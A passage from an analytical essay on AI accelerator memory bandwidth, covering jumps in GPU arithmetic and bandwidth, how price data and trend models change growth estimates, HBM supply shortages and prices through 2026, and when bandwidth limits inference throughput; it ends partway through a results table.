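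All these rates are for single chips. The total bandwidth of HBM shipped grows by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, mainly because companies buy more chips.

### Steps in arithmetic speed

Arithmetic speed also moves in steps, and the biggest are larger than any in bandwidth. In 2017 NVIDIA added tensor cores to the V100. These are circuits that only do matrix multiplication. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. A tensor core in the V100 multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, also in one cycle. The chip has 640 tensor cores and runs at 1.53 GHz:

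640 × 128 × 1.53 billion = 125 trillion operations per second

The P100 could perform 21 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so speed rose about sixfold in one generation, from the P100 to the V100. Epoch AI lists 31 trillion for the V100's ordinary cores, which means tensor cores contributed a factor of four and other improvements a factor of 1.5.

Arithmetic speed grew by about 60% a year from the C870 to the P100. The V100 then raised it sixfold in 13 months, which put it 2.7 years ahead of that trend. The P100's bandwidth had been 2.1 years ahead of its own trend. From the P100 to the V100, bandwidth rose by only 23%.

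The 32-bit series has an even larger step, but it came three years later because the first tensor cores accepted only 16-bit inputs. In 2020 the A100 added a format called TF32, which raised the top speed from 16 trillion operations per second to 156 trillion. That is 2.9 years ahead of trend if the trend ends with the V100, and 6.8 years ahead if it ends with the V100S, which appeared six months before the A100. The lower figure is fairer because the V100S was only slightly faster than the V100.

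Despite its name, TF32 uses only 19 bits per number in the multiplication, so part of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic.

Using numbers with fewer bits is the other main source of steps. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs much less area than one for 16-bit numbers, so more fit on a chip, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. NVIDIA introduced 16-bit arithmetic in its data-centre GPUs with the P100, 8-bit floating-point numbers with the H100 and 4-bit ones with the B200. The B300 gains more than usual from going from 8 bits to 4, with Del Sozzo and colleagues listing a 3.1-fold increase from 4,500 trillion to 14,000 trillion operations per second.

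Developers benefited from these steps only when they found ways to train or run models at lower precision. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated that a chip was about 8 times as fast using 16-bit tensor cores as using 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast using 8-bit tensor cores. At the rate 32-bit speed was doubling, those gains equal about seven and nine years of progress.

Estimates of how fast arithmetic has improved differ mostly because they treat these steps differently. Epoch AI gives 36% a year for 16-bit speed and counts the gain from tensor cores separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues put tensor cores in the same series as the other arithmetic circuits, because the two compete for chip area, and get 62% a year for all GPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in machine learning performance per chip at about 1.6 times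 a year since 2015. That is close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate, presumably because it includes the specialised circuits and narrower formats.

Huang's law goes furthest in combining such gains. Named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it tracks each chip's fastest arithmetic at any number width the chip supports. In a 2024 version, speed rises from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, about 1,000-fold in eight years. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of four, and skipping zeros in the data accounts for another factor of two, but only if the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Without these two changes, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 138%.

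Narrower number formats also let a chip read more weights per second, although bandwidth figures do not show this. A weight with half as many bits takes half as long to read. The P100 can read 366 billion 16-bit weights per second, and a B200 with 8 TB/s can read 16 trillion 4-bit weights per second, which is 44 times as many with 11 times the bandwidth. For models that tolerate narrower weights, the number of weights read per second therefore had additional steps in years when bandwidth did not change.

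Epoch AI judges that the industry had already made most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice, to 2 bits and then to 1.

### What launch prices add

Price-performance adds a second source of scatter. On a logarithmic scale, bandwidth per dollar is bandwidth minus price, so deviations in either one move the result. Launch prices have a residual of 0.19 log units around their own trend. If they vary independently of the chip's performance, the two residuals combine like the sides of a right triangle:

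bandwidth per dollar: √(0.20² + 0.19²) = 0.28

16-bit FLOP/s per dollar: √(0.40² + 0.19²) = 0.45

The fits give 0.30 and 0.47, so independent variation in prices accounts for nearly all the extra scatter. Measuring per dollar raises the residual by half for bandwidth and by about a sixth for arithmetic speed.

Some of this scatter may come from the price data rather than the market. NVIDIA rarely publishes a price for its top GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs.

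Even when a GPU's price is published, the price per GPU depends on which hardware is included. Epoch AI gives $5,700 for the P100. In another comparison, it divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, to include the links between GPUs and other hardware. NVIDIA sold its first such server, with P100s, for $129,000, or about $16,100 per GPU, which is almost three times the $5,700 figure.

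Epoch AI lists the H100 at $34,000 in that overview but uses $30,000 for 2023 in its study of chip purchases. This price difference is equivalent to five months of trend growth in FLOP/s per dollar, but more than two years of trend growth in bandwidth per dollar, which grows much more slowly.

The choice can reverse the direction of change. The H100, at $34,000, cost six times as much as the P100, at $5,700, and had 4.6 times the bandwidth. Bandwidth per dollar so fell by 23% in six years, while the fitted trend for the best GPUs rises by about 40% over the same period. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. When both chips use 16-bit numbers, the factor is about 8, and the rest appears to come from the H100's 8-bit arithmetic.

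Inflation matters for the same reason. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust prices for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year over the period, so adjusting for it would raise the growth of bandwidth per dollar from 5.6% to about 8%. Growth in 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar would rise from 37.5% to about 41%, a much smaller proportional change.

Bandwidth per dollar has grown because GPU prices have risen a little more slowly than bandwidth, not because of cheaper memory. Ma and Patterson found that a stack of HBM has become more expensive per GB/s over time, while ordinary server memory became cheaper until the shortage that began in 2025. The price of a GPU covers much more than its memory, including the processor and NVIDIA's profit.

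Prices also change after launch, and buyers don't switch to new chips immediately. Epoch AI therefore measured the computing performance per dollar of the chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The measure multiplies operations per second by the width of the numbers in bits, so halving the width and doubling the speed leaves a chip's performance unchanged.

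Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, so a steady 49% a year doesn't fit either part of the period.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of successive chips has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s (32% a year). An earlier Epoch AI study found a doubling every 2.3 years for 16-bit arithmetic (35% a year) and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs of the time (26% a year). These rates are below the 37.5% for NVIDIA's best GPUs but several times the growth rate of bandwidth per dollar.

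### Steps and waits, or a random walk

Fitting an exponential means assuming that chips scatter around a fixed line and that a chip far above the line doesn't help predict the next one. Two general models of technological progress are based on different assumptions.

Sood, James, Tellis and Zhu (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, proposed a "step and wait" model, in which performance stays constant for a time, jumps, and then stays constant again. The model estimates how long the waits last and how large the steps are. The researchers tested it on 25 technologies in six markets and found that it predicted performance better than smooth curves did, including a version of Moore's law.

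A single company's chips fit this description almost by definition. In the annual series of best GPUs, bandwidth did not change in four of the intervals, which would rarely if ever happen with random scatter around a line. The model is useful only if the waits and steps follow some pattern.

From the P100 to Rubin, NVIDIA raised its top bandwidth seven times. The average wait was 1.4 years and the average step a factor of 1.6, but the waits ranged from four months to three years. If each step made up for the time since the last one, longer waits would come before larger steps. The correlation between wait and step size is only about 0.4, which could be chance with seven steps. Sood and his co-authors also found that steps tend to be smaller in technologies that have already had many of them, but NVIDIA's latest step, a factor of 2.4, is its largest since the P100.

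Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of a quantity changes each year by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. In the simplest version, shocks are permanent, so a technology that gets ahead of its old trend has no tendency to return to it. They tested the model on the costs of 53 technologies by forecasting from early data and comparing the forecasts with later costs. The errors grew with the forecasting period about as the model predicts.

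The bandwidth data can be checked against this model. The yearly changes among the best GPUs vary by about 0.34 log units around their average. A random walk of *T* years with shocks of size σ typically strays from its own fitted line by:

σ × √(*T* ÷ 15)

For 18 years the formula gives a residual of 0.37, but the actual residual is 0.21, so bandwidth has returned to its line more than a random walk normally would. Much of this return comes from 2012 to 2015, when the best board alternated between models with one and two GPUs. Between 2016 and 2025 the shocks were smaller, about 0.26, and the formula gives 0.20, while the actual residual is 0.16. Nine yearly changes are too few to tell whether bandwidth follows a fixed line or a random walk.

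Rubin makes the fixed line less plausible. Extended to 2026, the line reaches 8.9 TB/s, but Rubin has 19.2 TB/s, 2.1 times as much. This gap is more than three times the typical residual. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for the B200 and B300 are for eight-GPU servers, where Rubin has only about 16 TB/s, still 1.8 times the value on the line. If bandwidth instead follows a random walk, the jump to Rubin is only 1.4 to 1.9 times the size of a typical shock.

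Rubin is nearly three years ahead of this line. AI Impacts' method gives only 1.4 years because it measures from the B200, which was already well above the line.

The three models make quite different predictions for the next few years:

| Model | Prediction for NVIDIA's best GPU |
|---|---|
| Fixed exponential line | 15 TB/s in 2028, less than Rubin already has; the line reaches Rubin's level in 2029 |
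| Steps and waits | 19.2 TB/s until about mid-2027, then about 31 TB/s |
| Random walk with drift | about 32 TB/s in 2028, with a typical range of 19 to 53 TB/s |

NVIDIA originally planned about 32 TB/s for Rubin Ultra in 2027, which would fit the last two. If the memory shortage leads NVIDIA to release a version with no more bandwidth than Rubin, the series will start to fall back toward the old trend line.

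## How steps in single chips spread through racks and the installed stock

The bandwidth of NVIDIA's best chip jumps when the company announces a new one, but most users wait much longer for the gain. Manufacturers need several quarters to build a new chip in large numbers, and data centres keep their old chips running. The average bandwidth of chips shipped therefore rises gradually, and the average across the installed stock rises more gradually still.

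### All the bandwidth shipped since 2022

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, equal to that of 21 million H100s, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year. For each quarter, it multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's bandwidth, then adds up the results for NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei.

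Some chip models come in versions with different bandwidths, and Epoch AI often has to guess which version sold best. Varying that choice gives 90% confidence intervals of 68 to 75 million TB/s for total bandwidth and 4.0 to 4.5 times a year for its growth. Other uncertainties are harder to quantify. Epoch AI counts chips when they ship, which may be months before anyone switches them on, and it does not subtract chips that operators have retired. It also leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras, whose chips use on-chip memory. About 3,300 Cerebras WSE-3 wafers would have as much bandwidth as all the chips in the estimate, but they could hold only 147 TB.

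Total bandwidth grows mostly because more chips are shipped. The bandwidth of NVIDIA's best GPU grows about 1.3 times a year, so the rest of the 4.1-fold annual growth, a factor of about 3.2, must come mainly from larger shipments. Even a big step in a single chip therefore looks small in the total. If every manufacturer switched on the same day to chips with 2.4 times the bandwidth, the size of Rubin's step, and shipped as many as before, the bandwidth of new shipments would be about seven months ahead of a trend of 4.1 times a year (ln 2.4 ÷ ln 4.1 = 0.62 years).

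Growth has probably slowed since early in that period. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If bandwidth shipments now grow at that rate too, the same overnight switch would put them almost a year ahead.

### How the H200 replaced the H100

NVIDIA reports its sales of the H100 and H200 together, so Epoch AI had to estimate how quickly the H200 replaced the H100. It assumed that the H200's share followed an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Three numbers define the curve: the date of its midpoint, the time the share takes to go from 20% to 80%, and its final level. Epoch AI drew many random combinations of these numbers and gave more weight to those that agreed with six pieces of public evidence.

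Four of the six pieces of evidence are rough shares for individual quarters. For example, Jensen Huang hand-delivered the first H200 to OpenAI in March 2024, and TrendForce reported that mass production began late in the second quarter, so Epoch AI put the share for that quarter at about 5%. By the end of the year, the H200 had become NVIDIA's main product because the Blackwell generation was delayed. The other two are totals for the H200 and for the whole generation.

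The table shows what these shares mean for the average chip. The last two columns apply the same shares to the change from the B200 to Rubin.

| Quarter | Share of new chip | Average, H100 to H200 (TB/s) | Gain | Average, B200 to Rubin (TB/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0% | 3.35 | | 8.0 | |
| First (Q2 2024 for the H200) | 5% | 3.42 | 2% | 8.6 | 7% |
| Second | 25% | 3.71 | 8% | 10.8 | 26% |
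| Third | 55% | 4.15 | 12% | 14.2 | 31% |
| Fourth | 85% | 4.58 | 10% | 17.5 | 24% |
| After the change | 100% | 4.80 | 5% | 19.2 | 10% |

The H200's 43% step in memory bandwidth raised the average across chips shipped by 8 to 12% in each of the three fastest quarters. The long-term trend for NVIDIA's best GPUs is about 6.7% a quarter, so the average chip improved somewhat faster than usual for nine months. The H200 became the majority of these shipments about a year after NVIDIA announced it.

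Some of this smoothness comes from the method. Epoch AI chose a smooth curve and estimated the quarterly shares from news reports, not sales figures. But the reports agree that the change took several quarters, and they can't plausibly be interpreted as showing a jump.

The installed stock changed even more slowly. Huang said NVIDIA had sold about 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's evidence is consistent with about 1.3 million H200s shipped by the end of that year, with another 700,000 unsold. If about a third of the 4 million were H200s, their average bandwidth was 3.8 TB/s, 14% more than if all had been H100s.

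### Rubin's first months

Rubin's step is large enough to be visible in average bandwidth even if Rubin replaces the B200 gradually over a year. If it takes over as quickly as the H200 took over from the H100, the average bandwidth of these GPUs will rise by about a quarter or more in each of three successive quarters, roughly four times the usual rate.

So far Rubin has started faster than the H200 did. NVIDIA shipped the first racks for revenue in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expected the fastest ramp-up in the company's history. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rubin sales reached the expected $20 billion for the quarter, which was 19% of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Rubin's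 share of the GPUs shipped was probably lower, because a Rubin system is likely to cost more than an older one.

On 1 December, NVIDIA's vice president Ian Buck said that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, as 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reports. Each rack has 72 GPUs, which gives:

1,000 × 72 × 19.2 TB/s = 1.38 million TB/s a month

That equals the bandwidth of 413,000 H100s, but is only 2% of Epoch AI's total of 70 million TB/s. At that pace, NVIDIA would need more than four years of Rubin shipments to match the bandwidth the five companies had already shipped. The stock has grown since Epoch AI made its estimate, so the true percentage is lower.

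It is fairer to compare Rubin's monthly addition with the growth of the stock. A total that grows by a factor of 4.1 a year grows 12.5% a month, which would be 8.7 million TB/s in the month after it reached 70 million. Rubin adds about a sixth of that each month. Rubin's production ramp, the fastest in NVIDIA's history, is therefore still a minor part of the growth in the world's total bandwidth, though its share will increase if production keeps rising.

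Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Most of the increase therefore came from shipping more chips, since average computing power per chip rose by only about 20%. Growth in total memory bandwidth can be split in the same way, between the number of chips and the bandwidth of each.

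### Linked groups of chips

When a model is split across several linked chips, the relevant bandwidth is the group's total. NVIDIA's standard H100 server links eight GPUs and has 27 TB/s in total. In March 2024 NVIDIA announced the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell GPUs and has 576 TB/s, 21 times as much.

The step is a factor of 15 compared with a server of eight H200s. Faster memory contributed a factor of 1.67, and the larger number of GPUs contributed a factor of nine. NVIDIA made the larger group possible with a new generation of NVLink, which doubled each GPU's link speed to 1.8 TB/s, and with switches that let every GPU in the rack communicate with all the others.

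The rack's lead over the trend depends on where the trend starts. NVIDIA's first server with NVLink was the DGX-1 of April 2016, which had eight P100s.

| Trend starts with | Last point before the rack | Trend growth per year | Step | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (2016) | Eight H100s (March 2022) | 29% | 21.5 | 10.0 |
| DGX-1 (2016) | Eight H200s (November 2023) | 28% | 15.0 | 10.6 |
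| C870, a single GPU (2007) | Eight H200s (November 2023) | 46% | 15.0 | 6.8 |

The first two results just reach the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. No single NVIDIA GPU since 2007 has come close to that. The third result falls short because a trend that starts with a single GPU already includes the increase from one to eight in 2016. The later start seems more reasonable, since linked groups hardly existed before then, but a result this close to the threshold is weak evidence. In May 2023, NVIDIA had announced the DGX GH200, a system of 256 linked GPUs with about 1,000 TB/s. Counting it would make the jump larger and put it ten months earlier, but most customers kept buying servers with eight GPUs.

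Google had linked far more chips years before. It connects its TPUs in groups called pods.

| Group | Announced | Chips | Total bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX-1, P100 | April 2016 | 8 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v2 pod | May 2017 | 256 | 154–179 |
| NVIDIA DGX-2, V100 | March 2018 | 16 | 14 |
| Google TPU v3 pod | May 2018 | 1,024 | 920 |
| Google TPU v4 pod | May 2021 | 4,096 | 4,900 |
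| NVIDIA H100 server | March 2022 | 8 | 27 |
| Google TPU v5p pod | December 2023 | 8,960 | 25,000 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | March 2024 | 72 | 576 |
| Google Ironwood pod | April 2025 | 9,216 | 68,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin NVL72 | January 2026 | 72 | 1,382 |

The GB200 rack did not set a bandwidth record across all makers. Google's 2018 pod already had 1.6 times the rack's bandwidth, and its v5p pod, announced three months before the rack, had 43 times the rack's. The bandwidth of Google's pods grew by about 112% a year from the v2 to the v5p, and Ironwood was almost exactly on that trend.

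Including Google moves the jump to 2017, when Google's first pod had more than 20 times the bandwidth of NVIDIA's newest eight-GPU server. That is twelve to thirteen years of growth at 28% a year. AI Impacts would probably discard this result, because the earlier trend would be based on only two servers, thirteen months apart.

A TPU connects directly to only four or six neighbours, so data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between. In an NVIDIA rack, any GPU can send data to any other at full speed through a switch. The difference matters for models that send each token to different chips in an unpredictable pattern. If we count only groups in which any chip can reach any other at full speed through a switch, the GB200 rack's jump remains.

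The jump disappears again if slower links count. In 2012, the supercomputer Titan at Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected 18,688 of NVIDIA's K20X boards, with a combined memory bandwidth of about 4,700 TB/s, over a network far slower than the boards' own memory. Whether the bandwidth of linked groups jumped therefore depends mostly on how fast a link must be to count.

Linking chips also adds no memory bandwidth to the installed stock. A rack of 72 GPUs has the same total bandwidth as nine servers with eight of the same GPUs each. The difference is that one model can use all of the rack's bandwidth. Epoch AI has begun to measure this effect with an index of capacity to run models, which includes memory and the links between chips as well as computing capacity. By that index, capacity for AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

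Rubin racks still have 72 GPUs, so memory bandwidth per rack rises by the same factor as bandwidth per chip, 2.4. NVIDIA planned to double the number of GPUs per rack with a larger design called Kyber. Shilov (2026) mentions rumours in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that the Kyber racks will slip from 2027 to 2028. Huang did not address the rumours.

### Supply limits

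The spread of a new chip also depends on how many its makers can build. An accelerator with HBM needs stacks of HBM, a processor made on one of the most advanced production lines, and packaging that joins the two on an interposer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, also does most of this packaging.

Epoch AI estimated the shares of HBM, packaging capacity and advanced processor production that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025. It worked out the number of chips from sales and inventories, multiplied it by what each chip needs, and compared the result with the world's supply. Manufacturers make processors about sixteen weeks before a chip ships and package them about eight weeks before, so it counted the supply from correspondingly earlier months. The four companies took more than 90% of the world's HBM (by value) and of TSMC's packaging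 capacity, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Epoch AI concludes that HBM and packaging were the main limits on output.

The percentages alone are weak evidence of a shortage. AI chip makers are almost the only buyers of HBM, so they would take most of it even if it were plentiful. For advanced processors, by contrast, they compete with phone makers and can outbid them. Better evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which reports that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out and that large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

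According to that account, packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly. Epoch AI uses estimates that TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. As packaging became easier to get, HBM became the tighter limit, and Epoch AI expects it to stay so through 2027. But I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports TrendForce's view that the packaging shortage has persisted and spread to production equipment and materials.

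Governments can cause sudden changes too. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls closed that market. American companies were meanwhile increasing their orders, and in the second half of 2025 the four designers used nearly all the HBM produced.

The shortage continued in 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) summarises SK Hynix's October results. The company said that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could ship. Counting orders still under negotiation, it had effectively sold its output through 2029. SK Hynix has reason to stress scarcity, but its 80% operating margin suggests that the shortage was real.

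HBM also competes with ordinary memory for production lines. In June, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described Korean reports that SK Hynix was slowing its conversion of lines to HBM4 and making more ordinary memory. Any slowdown was limited, because by October the company was mass-producing HBM4 and expected its shipments to overtake HBM3E within the quarter. Still, high server memory prices can delay the spread of a new HBM generation even when the technology works.

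A shortage can also make a slower chip the better choice. NVIDIA cut Rubin's bandwidth by 13%, which Nexithon Technologies also attributes to the supply of memory. If the cut lets NVIDIA build at least 15% more GPUs, it increases the total bandwidth shipped. The installed stock would then gain bandwidth even though the best chip lost some.

### Memory prices and bandwidth per dollar

Memory was already the largest part of an accelerator's production cost before the sharpest price rises. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Its ranges for the two dates, 42 to 62% and 54 to 73%, overlap, but they assume that all its cost estimates are wrong in the least favourable directions. More memory per chip explains much of the increase, since a B300 has twice the memory capacity of an H200.

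HBM prices then spiked in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. In July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who thought prices could more than double the next year. In September, TrendForce forecast that the average price per unit of HBM would rise 121% in 2027, partly because of a shift to newer, more expensive generations (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026), citing a report in the Korea Economic Daily, says a single 36 GB stack of HBM4 could rise from $600 to $1,300.

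A Rubin GPU has eight stacks, so its memory would cost $10,400 instead of $4,800. NVIDIA would pay $542 for each TB/s of bandwidth, up from $250. How much of this reaches customers depends on NVIDIA. Suppose a GPU sells for $50,000:

| How NVIDIA sets the price | New price | Change in bandwidth per dollar | Years of trend growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds only the extra $5,600 | $55,600 | −10% | 2 |
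| It keeps its 75% gross margin | $72,400 | −31% | 7 |

The last column uses the trend of 5.6% a year in bandwidth per dollar of launch price. Shilov reports that rising costs have already led NVIDIA to revise its prices for the next financial year. Rubin should still offer more bandwidth per dollar than the B200, unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much.

In August the investment bank Cantor reported that SK Hynix was charging NVIDIA about $32 per gigabyte of HBM4, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40 (박, 2026, *"HBM4 헐값이라더니"…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). At these prices, the memory costs $9,200 for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU and $17,300 for AMD's MI455X, which has 50% more memory. The two chips have almost the same bandwidth, so AMD would pay about 1.8 times as much as NVIDIA for each TB/s.

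High prices also favour bandwidth over capacity. TrendForce expects stacks of eight dies to cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte than stacks of twelve, because each stack needs a base die regardless of its height. But the shorter stack holds a third less memory, so it costs 20 to 27% less in total and has the same bandwidth. Cantor's contacts said that NVIDIA prefers eight-die stacks for Rubin Ultra because it wants to keep shipping about 15 million GPUs despite the memory shortage. Spreading the same number of memory dies over more stacks takes more base dies and packaging, which could make packaging the bottleneck again.

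## When bandwidth is the limit, and how much output a step adds

A chip with twice the memory bandwidth can generate text almost twice as fast for a single user, but it trains a model hardly any faster. When the chip serves many users at once, the gain depends on how many there are, how long their conversations are and how many chips share the model.

### The limit for one user

Because the chip rereads the weights it uses for every token, its decoding speed has a ceiling:

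tokens per second for one user ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, or 70 GB, the limit is 48 tokens per second on an H100 (3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB), 69 on an H200, 114 on a B200 and 274 on Rubin.

Good software can get close to this ceiling. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) reports about 90% of the theoretical speed on the RTX 4090, a gaming card, with a model of 7 billion weights. Fast data-centre GPUs tend to fall further short, because a GPU has to start hundreds of small programs for each token, and the time this takes does not shrink when the memory gets faster.

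### Batching and the crossover

Serving many users together, known as batching, gives far more total output. The time to read the weights stays the same while the arithmetic grows with every user, at two operations per weight. Setting the two times equal gives the number of users at which arithmetic takes over as the limit:

users at the crossover = FLOP/s × bytes per weight ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure includes a doubling from skipping zeros, so the table uses half of it for the H100 and H200. The B200's arithmetic speed comes from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, and Rubin's comes from NVIDIA.

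| GPU | 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte read | Crossover (users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 | 295 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 412 | 206 |
| B200 | 5,000 | 8.0 | 625 | 313 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 | 456 |

Each extra user adds output without slowing the others until the number of users reaches the crossover, beyond which more bandwidth does not help. The H200 reaches the crossover with fewer users than the H100 because it has faster memory but the same arithmetic circuits. Rubin reaches it with more users than the B200 because NVIDIA raised arithmetic speed by a factor of 3.5 and bandwidth by a factor of only 2.4.

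### Why long conversations weaken batching

The crossover formula counts only the weights. As imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out, every user also has a separate key-value cache, and the chip has to read all of these caches for each round of tokens. Batching therefore doesn't reduce the amount of cache data read per token.

With 8-bit weights and caches, an H200 running the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has room for 54 conversations of 8,000 tokens. It then reads 141 GB for each round of tokens, which takes 29 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 4. The memory fills up long before the chip reaches 206 users.

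Each additional user adds about 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic on an H200, the same time it takes to read a cache of about 2,100 tokens. If the average conversation is longer than about 2,100 tokens, bandwidth remains the limit no matter how many users share the chip.

### Prompts and training

A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together because they are all available from the start. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, it performs 4,000 operations for each 8-bit weight it reads. An H100 needs only 591 operations per weight to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, so arithmetic is the limit even with one user. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for the A100 and finds that decoding is the main source of inefficiency.

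Training on existing text works the same way, since the whole text is available from the start and each batch contains many thousands of tokens. The B300 offers a rough test, as it has more arithmetic speed and memory capacity than the B200 but the same bandwidth. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, racks of B300s trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as racks of B200s at the same scale. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model generates its own answers and part of the work is therefore decoding.

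### The H100 against the H200

The H200 reuses the H100's processor, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of memory. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of bandwidth, which rose by 43%, from that of capacity, which rose by 76%.

Most published comparisons come from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In its offline test, the system receives all requests at the start. In the server test, requests arrive at random times and the system has to answer within a time limit. The table also includes a test by SemiAnalysis that compares the chips at the same speed per user.

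| Test | Model | H200's lead over the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf, March 2024, both at 700 W | Llama 2 70B | up to 28% |
| MLPerf, March 2024, H200 at 1,000 W | Llama 2 70B | 43% server, 45% offline |
| MLPerf, April 2025, both at 700 W | Llama 2 70B | 6% server, 12% offline |
| SemiAnalysis, 38 tokens/s per user | Llama 3.3 70B | 79% |
| SemiAnalysis, 58 tokens/s per user | Llama 3.3 70B | 115% |
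| SemiAnalysis, 78 tokens/s per user | Llama 3.3 70B | 112% |

NVIDIA attributes the 2024 results to the H200's larger memory and extra power, although they look as if output follows bandwidth. With the larger memory, NVIDIA no longer had to split the model across GPUs, and arithmetic became the limit. The extra power then helped because it let the same circuits calculate faster.

A year later, the H200 had lost most of its lead over the H100. According to NVIDIA's *Speed Demon*, software raised the H100's output on this test by a factor of 1.5. xpu.pub notes that the H200 was 21% ahead of the H100's older scores, averaged over four tests, but only 6% ahead of the H100's new result on Llama 2 70B. With batching, eight H200s produced 34,988 tokens per second in the offline test, according to the 2025 scores listed by Wccftech. That is 4,374 per GPU, or 64 times the limit for one user.

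SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* finds a much larger advantage because it uses long prompts, of about 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000, and holds the speed per user constant. Under these conditions, output can grow more than bandwidth. Suppose two GPUs share the 70 GB model and each user gets 58 tokens per second, which leaves 17.2 milliseconds per token. Two H100s can read 116 GB in that time and two H200s 166 GB. After reading the weights, the H100s have time to read 46 GB of key-value caches and the H200s 96 GB, enough for 2.1 times as many users. The H200's larger memory also helps in this test, so bandwidth doesn't explain the whole advantage.

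An H200 can reach its arithmetic limit on MLPerf's Llama 2 test because the exchanges are short, but newer chips may not. AMD compared its MI355X with both of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs on Llama 2 70B, and the percentages in The Decoder imply that the B300 is only 4 to 14% faster than the B200. If arithmetic were the only limit, the B300 should be about 40% faster. One possible reason is that Blackwell GPUs can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which reduces the calculation time per user. With 8-bit caches, bandwidth would then limit a B200 in conversations of more than about 700 tokens. However, the speed comparison comes from a competitor, and the B300's software may have been less mature.

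### Waiting between chips

Operators who want very fast answers spread a model over many chips and add up their bandwidth. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated how far this can go. Their model of decoding uses the formula:

time per token = the longer of arithmetic time and transfer time + waiting time

The waiting time comes mainly from chips combining their partial results, which the researchers assume happens three times in each layer of the model. Their baseline chip has 4 TB/s of bandwidth and 96 GB of memory, each about half that of a B200. They applied the formula to three language models, using contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and up to 128 chips. In a revised version, *LIMINAL* (2025), they compared the predictions with real hardware and found an average error of 7.6%.

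The table shows their results for one user with a context of about 4,000 tokens.

| Chips | Total bandwidth (TB/s) | Llama 3 70B (tokens/s) | Llama 3 405B (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 486 | 86 |
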